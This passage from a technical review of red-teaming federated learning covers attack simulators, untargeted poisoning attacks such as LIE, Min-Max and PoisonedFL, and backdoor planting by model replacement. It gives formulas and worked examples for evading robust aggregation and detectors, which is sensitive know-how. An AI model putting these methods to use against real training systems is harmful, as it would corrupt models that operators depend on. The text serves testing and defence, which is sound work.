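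A backdoor with a visible mark also starts here. The simulation has to add the mark to the original picture, before the training software rescales the pixel values, because the attacker will eventually show the finished model an ordinary picture with a mark on it. Training software usually does rescale these values, and Dao and colleagues found that most attack implementations add the mark after that step. In the official code for one attack, A3FL, marked pictures could contain values from −2 to 2 on a scale where real ones run from 0 to 1, so the simulated attacker was using colours that no picture can contain. When Dao and colleagues fixed the error, the attack became much less effective.

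Code in the training loop can change the learning rate, the number of passes over the data, or the training goal. The simplest example is sign flipping, which reverses the gradient so that each step makes the model worse. Reversing the finished update instead can give very different results. Suppose a model has one parameter, currently 1, and its error is the square of that parameter. With a learning rate of 0.1, each honest step multiplies the parameter by 0.8. After 20 steps the parameter is about 0.01, so the honest update is −0.99.

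| | After 1 local step | After 20 local steps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest update | −0.20 | −0.99 |
| Finished update reversed | +0.20 | +0.99 |
| Gradient reversed at every step | +0.20 | +37.3 |

Reversing the gradient at every step multiplies the parameter by 1.2 each time, so the growth compounds. Blades uses this version of the attack, and the compounding probably helps explain why Li and colleagues saw much more damage with 20 local steps than with one. Test reports should therefore give the exact operation as well as the attack's name.

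To simulate an attacker who enlarges an update or writes one without any training, the software changes the update that the client sends out. In Flower's sample project, fed-poison-lab, one hostile client flips the signs of its updates before sending them, and the user compares plain averaging with the trimmed mean and Krum.

The fourth place is the server, where code that simulates a curious server belongs because it reads the updates as they arrive. Many simulators also run the hostile clients' code there for convenience. *FedMLSecurity* (Han, Buyukates and colleagues, 2024), an attack and defence benchmark, poisons the clients' updates on the server just before aggregation, because the code can then see every update in the round. Blades (Li and colleagues) does something similar for attacks that need coordination, since two simulated clients that had to exchange messages could end up waiting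 for each other forever.

This shortcut can give the attacker knowledge that no real client would have. ByzFL's sign-flipping function, for example, takes the honest clients' updates as its input. In a demonstration by González and colleagues, three honest clients send (1, 2, 3), (4, 5, 6) and (7, 8, 9), which average to (4, 5, 6). An attacker who knows this average can send its opposite, (−4, −5, −6). Plain averaging then gives (2, 2.5, 3). The trimmed mean gives (2.5, 3.5, 4.5), which is closer to the honest average but still below it, because the rule drops an honest client's values along with the attacker's.

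ByzFL also offers stronger versions of two attacks, useful as a worst case, that try a range of strengths and keep the one that pushes the combined update furthest from the honest average. TFLlib gives hostile clients only one another's updates, which is closer to what a group of infected phones could obtain. Running the same attack with and without access to the honest clients' updates would show how much its success depends on knowledge that a real attacker is unlikely to have.

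### Running with and without the attack

The tester now needs a comparison between an attacked model and an honest one:

```
function run(seed, hostile_ids):
    clients = split_dataset(seed)
    model = initial_model(seed)
    for round in 1 to 1000:
        selected = select_clients(clients, seed, round)
        updates = []
        for client in selected:
            hostile = client.id in hostile_ids
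            updates.add(client_update(model, client.data, hostile))
        inspect(updates)              # a curious server would act here
        model = model + aggregate(updates)
        record(round, accuracy(model), attack_success_rate(model))

for seed in 1 to 5:
    run(seed, hostile_ids = none)
    run(seed, hostile_ids = {3, 17})
```

The seed is a number that fixes the software's random choices. Both runs in a pair use the same seed, so they start from the same model, divide the data the same way and select the same clients in each round. Client selection needs its own stream of random numbers. If it shared one with the hostile code, an extra draw by that code would change which clients the server selected afterwards, and the runs would differ for reasons unrelated to the attack. Repeating the pair with several seeds shows how much the damage varies by chance.

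Benchmark software can generate these runs from a configuration file. An example for Blades, from Li and colleagues, lists 0 or 5 hostile clients, two aggregation rules, and three attacks (label flipping and another attack at two strengths), which Blades turns into 12 runs. Six of these have no hostile clients, so they repeat two honest baselines, one for each aggregation rule, three times. The repeats take time, but they are useful for checking the software. If all three use the same seed, any large difference between them points to a problem in it.

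The meaning of "without the attack" depends on the tool. Blades takes the hostile clients from a fixed total of 60, so when 40% are hostile, 24 clients stop contributing honest updates. Some of the lost accuracy may come from their missing data. ByzFL divides the data among the honest clients and adds the hostile ones on top, so the honest data stays the same. Blades therefore resembles an attack through compromised devices, while ByzFL resembles one through fake clients. A tester who uses the Blades approach can separate the effect of the attack from that of the missing data with a third run that leaves the hostile clients out.

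Setting the poisoning strength to 0.0 in fed-poison-lab may not switch the attack off. Users should check in the code whether this setting produces an honest update or multiplies the update by zero. A client that sends zeros still slows training, because the average includes them.

### Comparing the tools

Flower and NVIDIA FLARE are general frameworks that people also use for real deployments. Their main advantage for a red team is that client code can move from the simulator to a real system unchanged, but they supply few ready-made attacks. Flower's fed-poison-lab is deliberately tiny and works best as a template. Flower has asked its users to help design standard attack and defence components. NVIDIA's feature list for FLARE includes privacy tools such as homomorphic encryption, which allows calculations on encrypted numbers, but no attack library, so a team testing a FLARE system would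 probably have to write its own hostile client.

FedMLSecurity adds attacks and defenses to FedML, another framework that supports deployment as well as simulation. Its FedMLAttacker component runs the attacks, and its FedMLDefender component can apply defenses before, during or after aggregation. The user turns both on in a configuration file without changing the rest of the training code. Han and colleagues ran one experiment on real edge devices instead of simulated clients.

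The other tools are mainly for research. Blades and ByzFL concentrate on untargeted attacks and robust aggregation. Li and colleagues list extensibility as a design goal for Blades, and their short code examples for new attacks support this, although González and colleagues write that Blades isn't designed for other people to extend. ByzFL's clearer advantage is that its attacks and aggregation rules also work outside its simulator, so a tester can feed them updates saved from any other system. A complete ByzFL experiment needs only one JSON settings file.

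BackFed specialises in backdoors and trains clients in parallel. Its developers, Dao and colleagues, found that with 100 clients per round on CIFAR-10, it ran more than 7 times faster than FLPoison, an earlier benchmark for backdoors and data poisoning that trains clients one after another. They used four graphics cards, and the speed advantage was smaller with fewer clients. TFLlib covers the widest range of data and simulates unreliable devices, but Chen and colleagues chose to test it with plain FedAvg and no defences.

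*FedBlockParadox* (Digregorio, Bleggi and colleagues, 2025) simulates federated learning without a central server. The participants maintain a shared record, called a blockchain, and have to agree on which updates to accept. The user can choose how they agree, for example by competing to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computation or by electing a committee. The attacks alter labels, poison the data in other ways or add noise. They don't include a corrupt committee that approves bad updates, which would be an obvious attack to test in such a system.

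The table lists methods that each tool includes. The scale column gives the number of clients in experiments or examples, except where it gives a limit.

| Tool | Attacks | Defences | Data | Scale | Route to deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | Sign flipping in fed-poison-lab | Trimmed mean and Krum in fed-poison-lab | Any; synthetic in fed-poison-lab | Thousands of clients possible | Same code |
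| NVIDIA FLARE | No attack library | Mainly privacy tools | Any | Limit of 100 clients by default in version 2.5 | Same code |
| FedMLSecurity | 9, including 3 that recover data or labels | 16 | Images, text | Simulated clients and real edge devices | Through FedML |
| Blades | 6 untargeted | 6 in the main tests | Images, movement data | 30 to 60 clients | None |
| ByzFL | 6 untargeted | 10 robust rules, 4 preparatory steps | Images | 10 honest clients | None, but functions work separately |
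| BackFed | 14 backdoor | 17 | Images, text | 100 to 660,120 clients, 10 to 100 per round | None |
| TFLlib | 6 backdoor, 10 untargeted | None in the main tests | Images, text, tables | 100 clients, 10 per round | None |
| FedBlockParadox | 3 types | Median, Multi-Krum, accuracy checks | Images | Chosen by the user | None |

Flower and FLARE are in active development. Flower's *Changelog* (2026) dates version 1.33.0 to 5 August 2026, and Flower has since released version 1.35.0. NVIDIA has reached version 2.9.1 of FLARE. Frequent releases can change a test without the tester noticing. In mid-2026, Flower reduced the default number of simulated clients from 10 to 2. With two clients, one hostile client is half of the system, which is more than the median or trimmed mean can tolerate. Testers should set the number explicitly and record the software version. The research tools accompany papers,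 and even a recent paper's code may no longer be maintained, so it is worth checking for recent changes and unanswered bug reports before building a test on one of them.

Gradient inversion needs different tools. FedMLSecurity includes two attacks that reconstruct training examples and one that reveals their labels. According to Han and colleagues, Alibaba's FederatedScope also has attacks of this kind, and the open-source *breaching* library specialises in them. A gradient inversion test can be much smaller than a poisoning test because the attacker may need only one update. The tester trains one client on a known batch of pictures, gives the update to the attack code and compares the result with the originals. The test doesn't need hundreds of rounds or a second run without the attack, unless the tester also wants to know how the leak changes as the model improves.

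### What the simulators leave out

A simulated client normally finishes its work and delivers its update. Flower gives every client the same share of the machine, so simulated old phones train as fast as new ones unless the tester adds delays. TFLlib, the main exception among these tools, draws one number for the quality of each client's device and another for the quality of its connection. A client with a poor device does less local training, and a client with a poor connection is more likely to lose its update on the way to the server.

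BackFed can set a time limit on each client's training, which matters for attacks that need extra computation. One backdoor attack, IBA, keeps training the code that generates its mark until the backdoor succeeds often enough, and a real client doing this could miss the deadline. However, training time in a simulation depends on the tester's graphics card, so an attack that finishes within the limit there might take far too long on a phone.

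Some real systems are asynchronous, meaning the server uses each update when it arrives instead of waiting for the round to end. A late update may then be based on an old version of the model, and an attacker could choose when to send one. Chen and colleagues describe their setting as asynchronous, but TFLlib's server combines updates in rounds of fixed length. NVIDIA lists an asynchronous algorithm only as a possible feature of a FLARE release planned for early 2027. None of the tools in the table seems to offer a ready-made test of this timing problem.

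Simulators also skip most of the checks that decide who may connect. In version 2.5 of NVIDIA's FLARE, the simulator's source code imports a component called "EmptyAuthorizer", which suggests that the simulator doesn't enforce permissions. A hostile client in a simulation is already connected, so the test can't show whether an attacker could have registered it.

Both general frameworks offer a way to test this separately. NVIDIA's *Modes to Run NVFLARE* describes FLARE's proof-of-concept mode, a step between simulation and deployment that runs the server and each client as separate processes on one machine. The user submits jobs to the server as in a real system. Flower users can run fed-poison-lab on Flower's deployment engine and add encrypted connections and client authentication. It would make sense to search for strong attacks in the fast simulator and then repeat the few best ones in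 a more realistic set-up.

Simulations often leave out cryptography too. Dao and colleagues assume a server that sees every update unencrypted, so many of BackFed's defences would conflict with secure aggregation, which reveals only the sum of the updates to the server. A gradient inversion test on a single update would also give a curious server more information than secure aggregation allows. The tester can correct this without cryptography by passing only the sum to the attack code. Testing the cryptography itself requires the real protocol. Flower includes secure aggregation, and NVIDIA's *What's new* describes an example that uses homomorphic encryption in the FLARE simulator.

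Device attestation is harder to simulate because it depends on hardware. A special part of the processor signs a statement about which software the machine is running, and the server can refuse machines with altered software. NVIDIA's FLARE 2.7.0 introduced protection of this general kind for systems with suitable AMD processors and NVIDIA graphics cards, according to *What's New in FLARE v2.7.0*, and *What's New in FLARE v2.8.0* lists improvements to the attestation. If attestation worked perfectly on every client, an attacker couldn't change the training loop or the outgoing update but could still feed the approved software false data. A tester can approximate this by allowing hostile code only in the data loader. Testing whether an attacker can defeat the attestation itself requires the actual machines.

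The tester also has to guess how data differs between the real clients. Chen and colleagues point out that large hospitals tend to have more patients and fewer misdiagnoses than small ones. A Dirichlet split can produce large and small clients, but it doesn't make the small ones' labels less accurate. An operator could improve the simulation by asking each hospital how many patients it has with each diagnosis and dividing a public dataset in the same proportions. The tester would still have to add by hand the differences between the hospitals' scanners and their doctors' judgements.

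## Experiments on attacks that degrade the whole model

Most experiments on untargeted poisoning come from researchers who want to show that their new attack defeats existing defences. They simulate a federation, typically make about 20% of the clients hostile, and measure how far the model's accuracy falls under several robust aggregation rules, four of which come up repeatedly.

### How four robust rules work

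The median, also called the coordinate-wise median, takes the middle value of each parameter. The trimmed mean drops the $m$ highest and $m$ lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. The operator sets $m$ to the number of hostile updates the rule should withstand.

Krum compares whole updates. If $n$ clients send updates $u_1, \dots, u_n$, each update gets a score, the sum of its squared distances to its $n-m-2$ nearest neighbours, $N(i)$:

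$$\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The server keeps the update with the lowest score and ignores the others.

Norm clipping shrinks any update larger than a limit $C$ and then averages as usual:

$$u_i \;\rightarrow\; u_i \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert u_i \rVert}\right)$$

Unlike RoFL, which discards an oversized update, clipping keeps it and preserves its direction.

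Suppose five honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 for a single parameter, so their average and median are both 1.0. Two hostile clients want to lower the result. The table shows the results when both send −10 and when both send 0.86, with $m$ set to 2 and the clipping limit set to 1.2.

| Rule | Both send −10 | Both send 0.86 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −2.14 | 0.96 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
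| Trimmed mean | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Krum | 0.9, 1.0 or 1.1 (a tie) | 0.86 |
| Norm clipping | 0.37 | 0.96 |

If both hostile clients send −10, they wreck the plain average, but the median only falls to 0.9, and no pair of values could push it lower. Sending 0.86 moves the median just as far, although 0.86 is only one standard deviation below the honest average and lies between two honest values. Krum ignores −10 but selects 0.86, because the two hostile updates are each other's nearest neighbours at a distance of zero. Nobody could identify the hostile clients by the size of their 0.86 updates. Only the exact match between the two might look suspicious, and a little random noise would hide it.

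### From obvious attacks to inconspicuous ones

In sign flipping, a client sends $-\gamma u$ instead of its honest update $u$, where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the attack. In the example, two clients that send −1.0 instead of 1.0 lower the plain average to 0.43. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean handle attacks like this well because the hostile values stand out. Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum in 2017, and Yin and colleagues analysed the median and trimmed mean in 2018.

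Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg showed in 2019 that an attacker doesn't have to stand out. Their attack, *A Little Is Enough*, or LIE, takes the honest average $\bar u$ and shifts each parameter by a fraction of its standard deviation $\sigma$ across clients:

$$\tilde u = \bar u - z\,\sigma$$

The attacker picks $z$ so that enough honest clients lie further out than the hostile ones to form a majority with them. With $m$ hostile clients among $n$, this takes $s = \lfloor n/2 + 1 \rfloor - m$ honest clients. If honest values follow a bell curve, the largest $z$ that works has a share $(n-m-s)/(n-m)$ of the curve below it. In the example, $s$ is 2, the share is 0.6 and $z$ is about 0.25. The hostile clients send 0.96, a more cautious value than 0.86, and it becomes the median. With 50 clients, $z$ is about 0.34 for 12 hostile clients and 1.43 for 24.

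A small shift in every parameter is hard to detect because honest clients also differ from the average in every parameter. An honest update is typically at a distance of $\lVert\sigma\rVert$ from the average, and the hostile update is at a distance of $z\lVert\sigma\rVert$. When $z$ is below 1, the hostile update is closer to the average than a typical honest one, so a rule such as Krum will tend to select it.

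*Fall of Empires*, a 2020 paper by Cong Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, describes inner-product manipulation, an attack on the direction of the combined update. The hostile clients send a negative multiple of the honest clients' average update, $\tilde u = -\epsilon \bar u$. The attack succeeds if the combined update points away from the honest average, meaning their inner product is negative. Against plain averaging, two hostile clients among seven need an $\epsilon$ above 2.5. Against Krum, a small $\epsilon$ can work better if honest clients disagree. Suppose the honest updates are −1, 0, 1, 2 and 3, which average 1, and both hostile clients send −0.1. Krum gives −0.1 the lowest score, 0.82, compared with 1.02 for the honest 0, so it selects −0.1 and the parameter moves slightly in the wrong direction.

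In the same year Fang, Cao, Jia and Gong turned the choice of update into an optimisation problem that an attacker can solve for a particular rule. Let $g$ be the combined update without the attack, $\tilde g$ the combined update with it, and $s$ a list of +1s and −1s for the direction in which each parameter would honestly move. The attacker tries to maximise

$$s^{\top}(g - \tilde g)$$

Against Krum, the hostile clients send $-\lambda s$. The attacker starts with a large $\lambda$, runs Krum privately, and halves $\lambda$ until Krum selects the hostile update. Against the median and trimmed mean, the attacker sends values just beyond the most extreme honest one on the opposite side. In the example, both hostile clients send values slightly below 0.8, which lowers the trimmed mean to 0.90, compared with 0.92 when they send 0.86.

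Shejwalkar and Houmansadr dropped the need to know the rule in 2021, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*. Their hostile update is $\tilde u = \bar u + \gamma p$, where $p$ is a harmful direction such as the opposite of the honest average. The attacker uses the largest $\gamma$ that keeps the update within the spread of the honest ones. The Min-Max version limits its distance from any honest update:

$$\max_i \lVert \tilde u - u_i \rVert \;\le\; \max_{i,j} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert$$

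Min-Sum limits the total squared distance:

$$\sum_i \lVert \tilde u - u_i \rVert^2 \;\le\; \max_i \sum_j \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2$$

The second condition requires the hostile update to be no further from the honest average than the furthest honest update is. Both versions send 0.8 in the example, though they can differ when there are many parameters.

Defenders responded with rules that use more information. FLTrust, from 2021, has the server train on a small clean dataset of its own and weight each client's update by how closely it resembles the server's. FLDetector, from 2022, follows each client over several rounds and looks for updates inconsistent with that client's earlier ones.

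### Pushing in the same direction for many rounds

For LIE, inner-product manipulation, Min-Max and the attack by Fang et al., the attacker must know the honest clients' updates, or at least estimate them from compromised clients' data. The attacker also plans only one round at a time. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) argue in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* that planning this way is why these attacks often achieve little.

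One experiment tested two earlier attacks on a handwritten-digit recogniser protected by the trimmed mean: a 2020 attack by Fang and co-authors, and MPAF, in which fake clients pull the model towards a random one. It measured the share of parameters for which the malicious update changed direction from one round to the next. With MPAF, the share was above 35% in every round. With Fang's attack, it was about 10% for the first 1,000 rounds or so, while the model's error was high. It later passed 40%, and the model recovered.

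Reversals matter because pushes in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a defence lets through a push of 0.1 per round. After 1,000 rounds in the same direction, the pushes add up to 100. If each push were equally likely to go up or down, the total would typically be about 3 in either direction.

The attack that Xie and colleagues designed, PoisonedFL, never reverses. It uses fake clients and works as follows:

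1. Before the attack, the attacker tosses a coin for each parameter to decide whether to push it up or down. All the fake clients use this direction throughout.
2. In each round, the attacker looks at how the shared model changed in the previous round and subtracts an estimate of the fake clients' contribution. The remainder suggests how large honest changes are for each parameter, and the fake updates copy those proportions.
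3. The attacker scales the fake updates to a multiple, initially 8, of the size of the model's last change.
4. The attacker then checks whether the updates are getting past the defence. If they weren't, about half of the parameters would have moved in the chosen direction over the last 50 rounds by chance. Unless the share is clearly above half, the attacker multiplies the scale by 0.7, down to a minimum of 0.5.

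The fourth step gives the attacker feedback even if they know nothing about the defence. It is also very sensitive, since in a model with a million parameters, a match of about 50.12% passes the test at the 1% significance level that Xie and colleagues use.

The experiments simulated 1,200 real clients and 240 fake ones, and the server selected 10% of all clients each round. The table gives the percentage of handwritten digits that the final model misclassified. Random guessing would be wrong about 90% of the time.

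| Rule | No attack | LIE | Fang et al. | Min-Max | MPAF | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 2.1 | 2.3 | 13.7 | 97.9 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| Median | 4.7 | 4.3 | 8.4 | 8.5 | 8.7 | 86.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 2.8 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| Multi-Krum | 2.1 | 2.3 | 6.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 75.3 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 6.9 | 31.0 | 90.3 |

PoisonedFL's lead is more impressive because the comparison gave LIE, Min-Max and the attack by Fang and his co-authors every honest client's update. Across five datasets and nine aggregation methods, PoisonedFL reduced the model to roughly random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. It did the least damage to a model of shopping habits protected by a defence called FLAME, raising its error from 12% to 28%. An older attack occasionally did better. On the shopping data with the trimmed mean, for example, Fang's attack produced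 a 70% error, compared with 54% for PoisonedFL.

In PoisonedFL, a malicious client's updates have the same pattern of signs every round, which makes the client easy to distinguish from an honest one. Xie and colleagues built a detector that caught this pattern, then adapted the attack to flip a small random fraction of the signs each round. The adapted attack evaded the detector and lost little of its effect, so testing only against the original attack would have overstated how well the detector works.

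The main doubt concerns the 240 fake clients, because an attacker would need 2 million fakes to reach the same ratio in a system with 10 million phones. Xie and colleagues also tried smaller shares, down to 1%, and found that the attack was less effective with fewer fakes.

### Hostile clients that never communicate

XFED, the attack by Mouri and colleagues, uses malware on real phones that each work alone. If $\phi$ is the result of a phone's honest training, the phone sends

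$$\tilde\phi = \phi + \mu\psi, \qquad \psi = -\frac{\phi}{\lVert\phi\rVert}$$

To set the scale $\mu$, the phone takes the median of each parameter's past changes in the shared model and adds four times their typical deviation from that median. The magnitude of the resulting vector is $\mu$. The phone thus uses the shared model's normal movement to estimate how much deviation the server tolerates. A second version of XFED uses only the signs of $\phi$ to set the direction.

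The notation suggests how infected phones that never communicate can all push the model in the same direction. Mouri and colleagues define $\phi$ as the client's whole trained model, although they often call it an update. Taken literally, the formula shrinks every parameter towards zero. For example, a model with parameters 3 and 4 has size 5, so with $\mu = 0.5$ the phone would send 2.7 and 3.6. All clients in a round start from the same model, so the malware would make every infected phone pull that model towards zero in every round.

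XFED's results vary by defence more than the paper's claim to outperform earlier attacks suggests. With 20% of clients hostile, its main version lowered a digit recogniser's accuracy by 79 percentage points under FLAME and 81 under SignGuard, both recent filters. The drop was much smaller under two older, simpler defences, at 12 points under the median and 15 under the trimmed mean. The 2020 attack by Fang and his co-authors lowered accuracy more than XFED did under both of these, by 14 and 21 points respectively.

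FLTrust limited XFED's damage on the same task to about 7 points, and Mouri and colleagues recommend it where the server can collect a small clean dataset. That dataset has to be representative. On shopping data, accuracy fell from 74% to 62% as they made the clean dataset's mix of classes more lopsided.

### Using late updates as cover

In semi-asynchronous training, the server combines updates at regular intervals without waiting for every client. Late updates start from older models, so honest updates differ more from one another and hostile ones are harder to detect. *PoiSAFL* (Pang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack designed for this setting.

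The attacker first trains a "seed" model to give wrong answers. Each hostile client then trains a model that partly imitates the seed and partly learns the correct labels, until its error is no worse than the attacker would expect from a very late honest client. The attacker then scales the model so that its distance from the shared model is also typical of a late update. The three steps are meant to evade defences that check similarity, accuracy and how confident a model is in its predictions.

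Pang and colleagues simulated 60 clients, 12 of them hostile. The figures below are losses of accuracy, in percentage points, for a model that recognises clothing and was trained on evenly divided data. In the last column, the attacker knows what type of defence the server uses and leaves out precautions that aren't needed against it.

| Rule | Best earlier attack | PoiSAFL | PoiSAFL, defence type known |
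|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 7.1 | 58.8 | 79.0 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.8 | 36.2 | 79.5 |
| Norm clipping | 2.3 | 12.7 | 69.3 |

In the norm-clipping row, the attack caused a loss of 12.7 points when the attacker didn't know what type of defence to expect. The adaptive attack, in which the same attacker was told the type, caused more than five times that loss. A tester who saw only the first result might think clipping was fairly effective.

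The attacker also has more influence than its share of clients (12 of 60), because hostile clients send an update after every unit of time, while honest clients take between one and six units to train. If the honest clients are spread evenly over the six speeds, hostile updates make up about 38% of an average round. Plain semi-asynchronous averaging often gives recent updates more weight. If the weights were inversely proportional to lateness, hostile updates would have about half the total weight. The earlier attacks in the comparison ran on clients with ordinary speeds, so part of PoiSAFL's lead must come from its clients taking part more often.

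Even so, PoiSAFL wasn't always the most damaging attack. Under FLARE, a defence that compares one of the last layers of each client's model, an object-recognition model lost 45 points to simple label flipping and 22 to PoiSAFL. Simple attacks are therefore still worth including in red-team tests.

### When designers' results disagree

In *Good Gradients Poison Your Model* (AAAI 2026), Zhao, Shi and colleagues start from the idea that every defence has a boundary around the updates it will accept. Their attack, BAPerturb, estimates the centre of the accepted region from the server's previous update. It then chooses a starting point near the edge and changes the signs of some parameters in an attempt to harm the model without crossing the boundary.

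Zhao and colleagues simulated at least 1,000 clients and 2,000 rounds. On CIFAR-10, their attack made the final model misclassify 84% of images under the median and 90% under the trimmed mean. Under FLAME, the error was only 18%, compared with 77% for an earlier attack called FedPerturb. Under Multi-Krum, it was 46%, compared with 90% for the Min-Max attack. They report only that fewer than half of the clients were hostile. Without the exact share, an operator can't tell whether a similar attacker could exist in a real deployment.

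Zhao and colleagues' results for older attacks also conflict with those in the PoisonedFL paper. Both groups tested LIE and Min-Max on CIFAR-10 with median aggregation. Xie and colleagues measured an error of about 34% both without an attack and under LIE, and 55% under Min-Max. Zhao and colleagues measured errors of 74% under LIE and 11% under Min-Max, which reverses the ranking. They used a larger neural network and different training settings.

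PoisonedFL itself did much worse when Mouri and colleagues ran it for comparison with their own attack, XFED. Xie and colleagues, who designed PoisonedFL, reported that it lowered a digit recogniser's accuracy by about 82 points under the median defence and 85 under FLTrust. Mouri and colleagues measured drops of 8 and 7 points. They used evenly divided data and a different network, and selected every client in each round. Xie and colleagues had found that the attack still worked when they varied the unevenness of the data and the share of clients selected, so those two differences may not explain the gap. The length of training could, because PoisonedFL relies on small pushes adding up over many rounds. Xie and colleagues trained their digit recogniser for well over 2,000 rounds, while some of the runs by Mouri and colleagues lasted about 250. The two versions of the code may also differ.

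An attack designer's experiment can still show that the attack is possible under the stated assumptions. One run in which 17% of clients ruin a model protected by the median disproves the claim that the median always stops that share of attackers. It doesn't show how likely the same result is with another model, another dataset or a different number of rounds. The designers choose these conditions, and they have more reason to tune their own attack than the ones they compare it with. Independent re-tests remove some of that bias. The assumed share of hostile clients remains a problem when applying the results to phones, since 20% is 2,000 times the 0.01% that Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest as a practical limit.

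### An attacker with its own simulator

An attacker can also do what a red team does and rehearse. Li, Sun and Zheng (2022), in *Learning to Attack Federated Learning*, let a program work out its own attack in a simulation of the system it is attacking. The hostile clients know the server's aggregation rule, the learning rate, the number of clients, the share selected and the number of rounds. They don't have the honest clients' data or updates. The attack has three phases:

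1. For the first 100 rounds, the hostile clients do no harm. They watch how the shared model changes and use gradient inversion to reconstruct pictures that resemble the honest clients' training data. A second program, trained on 200 real pictures that the hostile clients own, removes some of the noise.
2. The attacker builds a simulated server and simulated honest clients, using the real and reconstructed pictures as data. A reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and error, attacks this simulated federation over and over. Its reward is the increase in the model's error.
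3. From round 100 onwards, the hostile clients use the latest version of the learned attack. The program keeps improving it until round 400.

The program sets only three numbers in each round, because choosing millions of parameter changes individually would leave too many possibilities to search. The numbers control how many steps to train towards a higher error, how closely to follow the honest clients' direction, and how much to enlarge the result. The program bases them on the last hidden layer of the current model and the number of hostile clients selected. The attacker has time for this because real servers typically wait 1 to 10 minutes for clients to respond, so the first 100 rounds alone would give it about 1.7 to 17 hours.

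Li, Sun and Zheng tested the attack on digit recognition with 100 clients, 20 of them hostile, and selected 10 clients per round. Under Krum, accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing, soon after the attack began. Under a stronger defence, which clips updates before taking the median, accuracy fell to around 50%.

The learned attack did better than the older ones mainly because it planned ahead. In one run, the server happened to select five hostile clients at around round 200, and accuracy dropped sharply under every attack. It recovered quickly under the others but stayed low under the learned attack. With 20 hostile clients among 100, a random group of 10 includes at least five of them about once in 40 rounds, which is often enough for an attack that can make the damage last.

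The results with fewer attackers are the most useful for a red team. With 10 hostile clients among 100, neither inner-product manipulation nor the attack by Fang and his co-authors did meaningful damage, even though both had access to honest clients' updates. The learned attack succeeded with 8 hostile clients. A tester who ran only the two older attacks could have concluded that the system was safe against 10. None of the attacks did significant damage with 7, but a longer search might find one that does.

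A red team can run the same kind of search more easily than an outsider. It already has a simulator and knows the defence, so it needs to reconstruct pictures only if it wants to know whether a real attacker could do so. Li, Sun and Zheng found that reconstruction helped but wasn't essential. Accuracy under attack was less than 10% with reconstruction and rose to 20% without it. A team with little computing time could let the program adjust only the strength and timing of a known attack, such as Min-Max or PoisonedFL.

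However, Li, Sun and Zheng found that the learned attack's strength varied widely between runs for some divisions of the data, and that more training sometimes weakened it. They suggest testing the saved versions of the attack separately and keeping the best. A red team that does this should choose the attack using one set of random seeds and measure the damage with another, since the chosen version may have done well partly by luck.

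## Experiments on attacks that plant a backdoor

A successful backdoor barely changes a model's accuracy, so backdoor experiments also measure how often the hidden behaviour appears and how long it lasts after the attacker leaves.

### Scoring a backdoor

Most image experiments use a trigger, such as a small patch of coloured pixels. The attack success rate is the share of ordinary test pictures that the model gives the attacker's target label after the tester adds the trigger. The tester should leave out pictures that already belong to the target class, because the model would give them that label anyway, which can make a failed attack look like a partial success. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, recorded a 10% success rate for an attack that had failed completely, because a tenth of their pictures showed birds, the target class.

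If the trigger is a natural feature, such as a car's colour, there may be few suitable test pictures. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested each of their car backdoors on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of only three photographs. A success rate of 100% then shows that the backdoor works on those three cars, but it is weaker evidence that the backdoor works on, for example, green cars in general.

Experiments should report the model's ordinary accuracy alongside the attack's success rate, and compare that accuracy with a run that has no attackers. *PoiCGAN* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2026) presents an attack that makes a model mistake one class of industrial image for another. The attack lowers ordinary accuracy by up to 8.87%, which a factory that regularly checks its defect detector would probably notice, although the paper describes the attack as stealthy.

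The third measurement is durability. *Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) defines a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until its success rate drops below a threshold, set at 50%. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) instead fixes the number of honest rounds and reports the success rate at the end of them. Either method works as long as the attacker has stopped. *SoK* reviewed 19 studies of backdoors that several clients plant together, and 12 reported no period of purely honest training after the attack.

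### Replacing the whole model

An attacker who just trains on mislabelled pictures gets little from it, because the server averages the update with many honest ones. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found a way to cancel the averaging. Say that the attacker has trained a backdoored model $w^*$ and wants it to become the next shared model. With the FedAvg formula, and $a$ for the attacker, this requires

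$$w^* = w_t + \frac{n_a}{n}\Delta_a + \sum_{k \neq a}\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k$$

Solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_a = \frac{n}{n_a}\Big[(w^*-w_t)-\sum_{k\neq a}\frac{n_k}{n}\Delta_k\Big] \approx \frac{n}{n_a}(w^*-w_t)$$

The attacker can't see the honest updates in the sum, but late in training they point in different directions and largely cancel out, so ignoring them introduces little error. If all clients have equal weight, $n/n_a$ is the number of clients in the average.

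Suppose ten clients have equal weight, a parameter is at 2.00, and the attacker wants it at 5.00. The nine honest updates add up to +0.10.

| Attacker's update | Average of all ten | New parameter |
|---|---|---|
| +3.00, without a multiplier | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| +30.00, multiplied by ten | 3.01 | 5.01 |
| +30.00, which the server clips to +0.50 | 0.06 | 2.06 |

Norm clipping counters this attack because the multiplier that makes the attack work also makes the update very large, as the last row shows.

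The attack is also less effective early in training, when the honest clients mostly agree. If all nine sent +1.00, the same hostile update would take the parameter to 5.90 and miss the target. The honest clients' later updates would also overwrite the backdoor. In a run of 10,000 rounds, Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted in the very early rounds disappeared quickly, while those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

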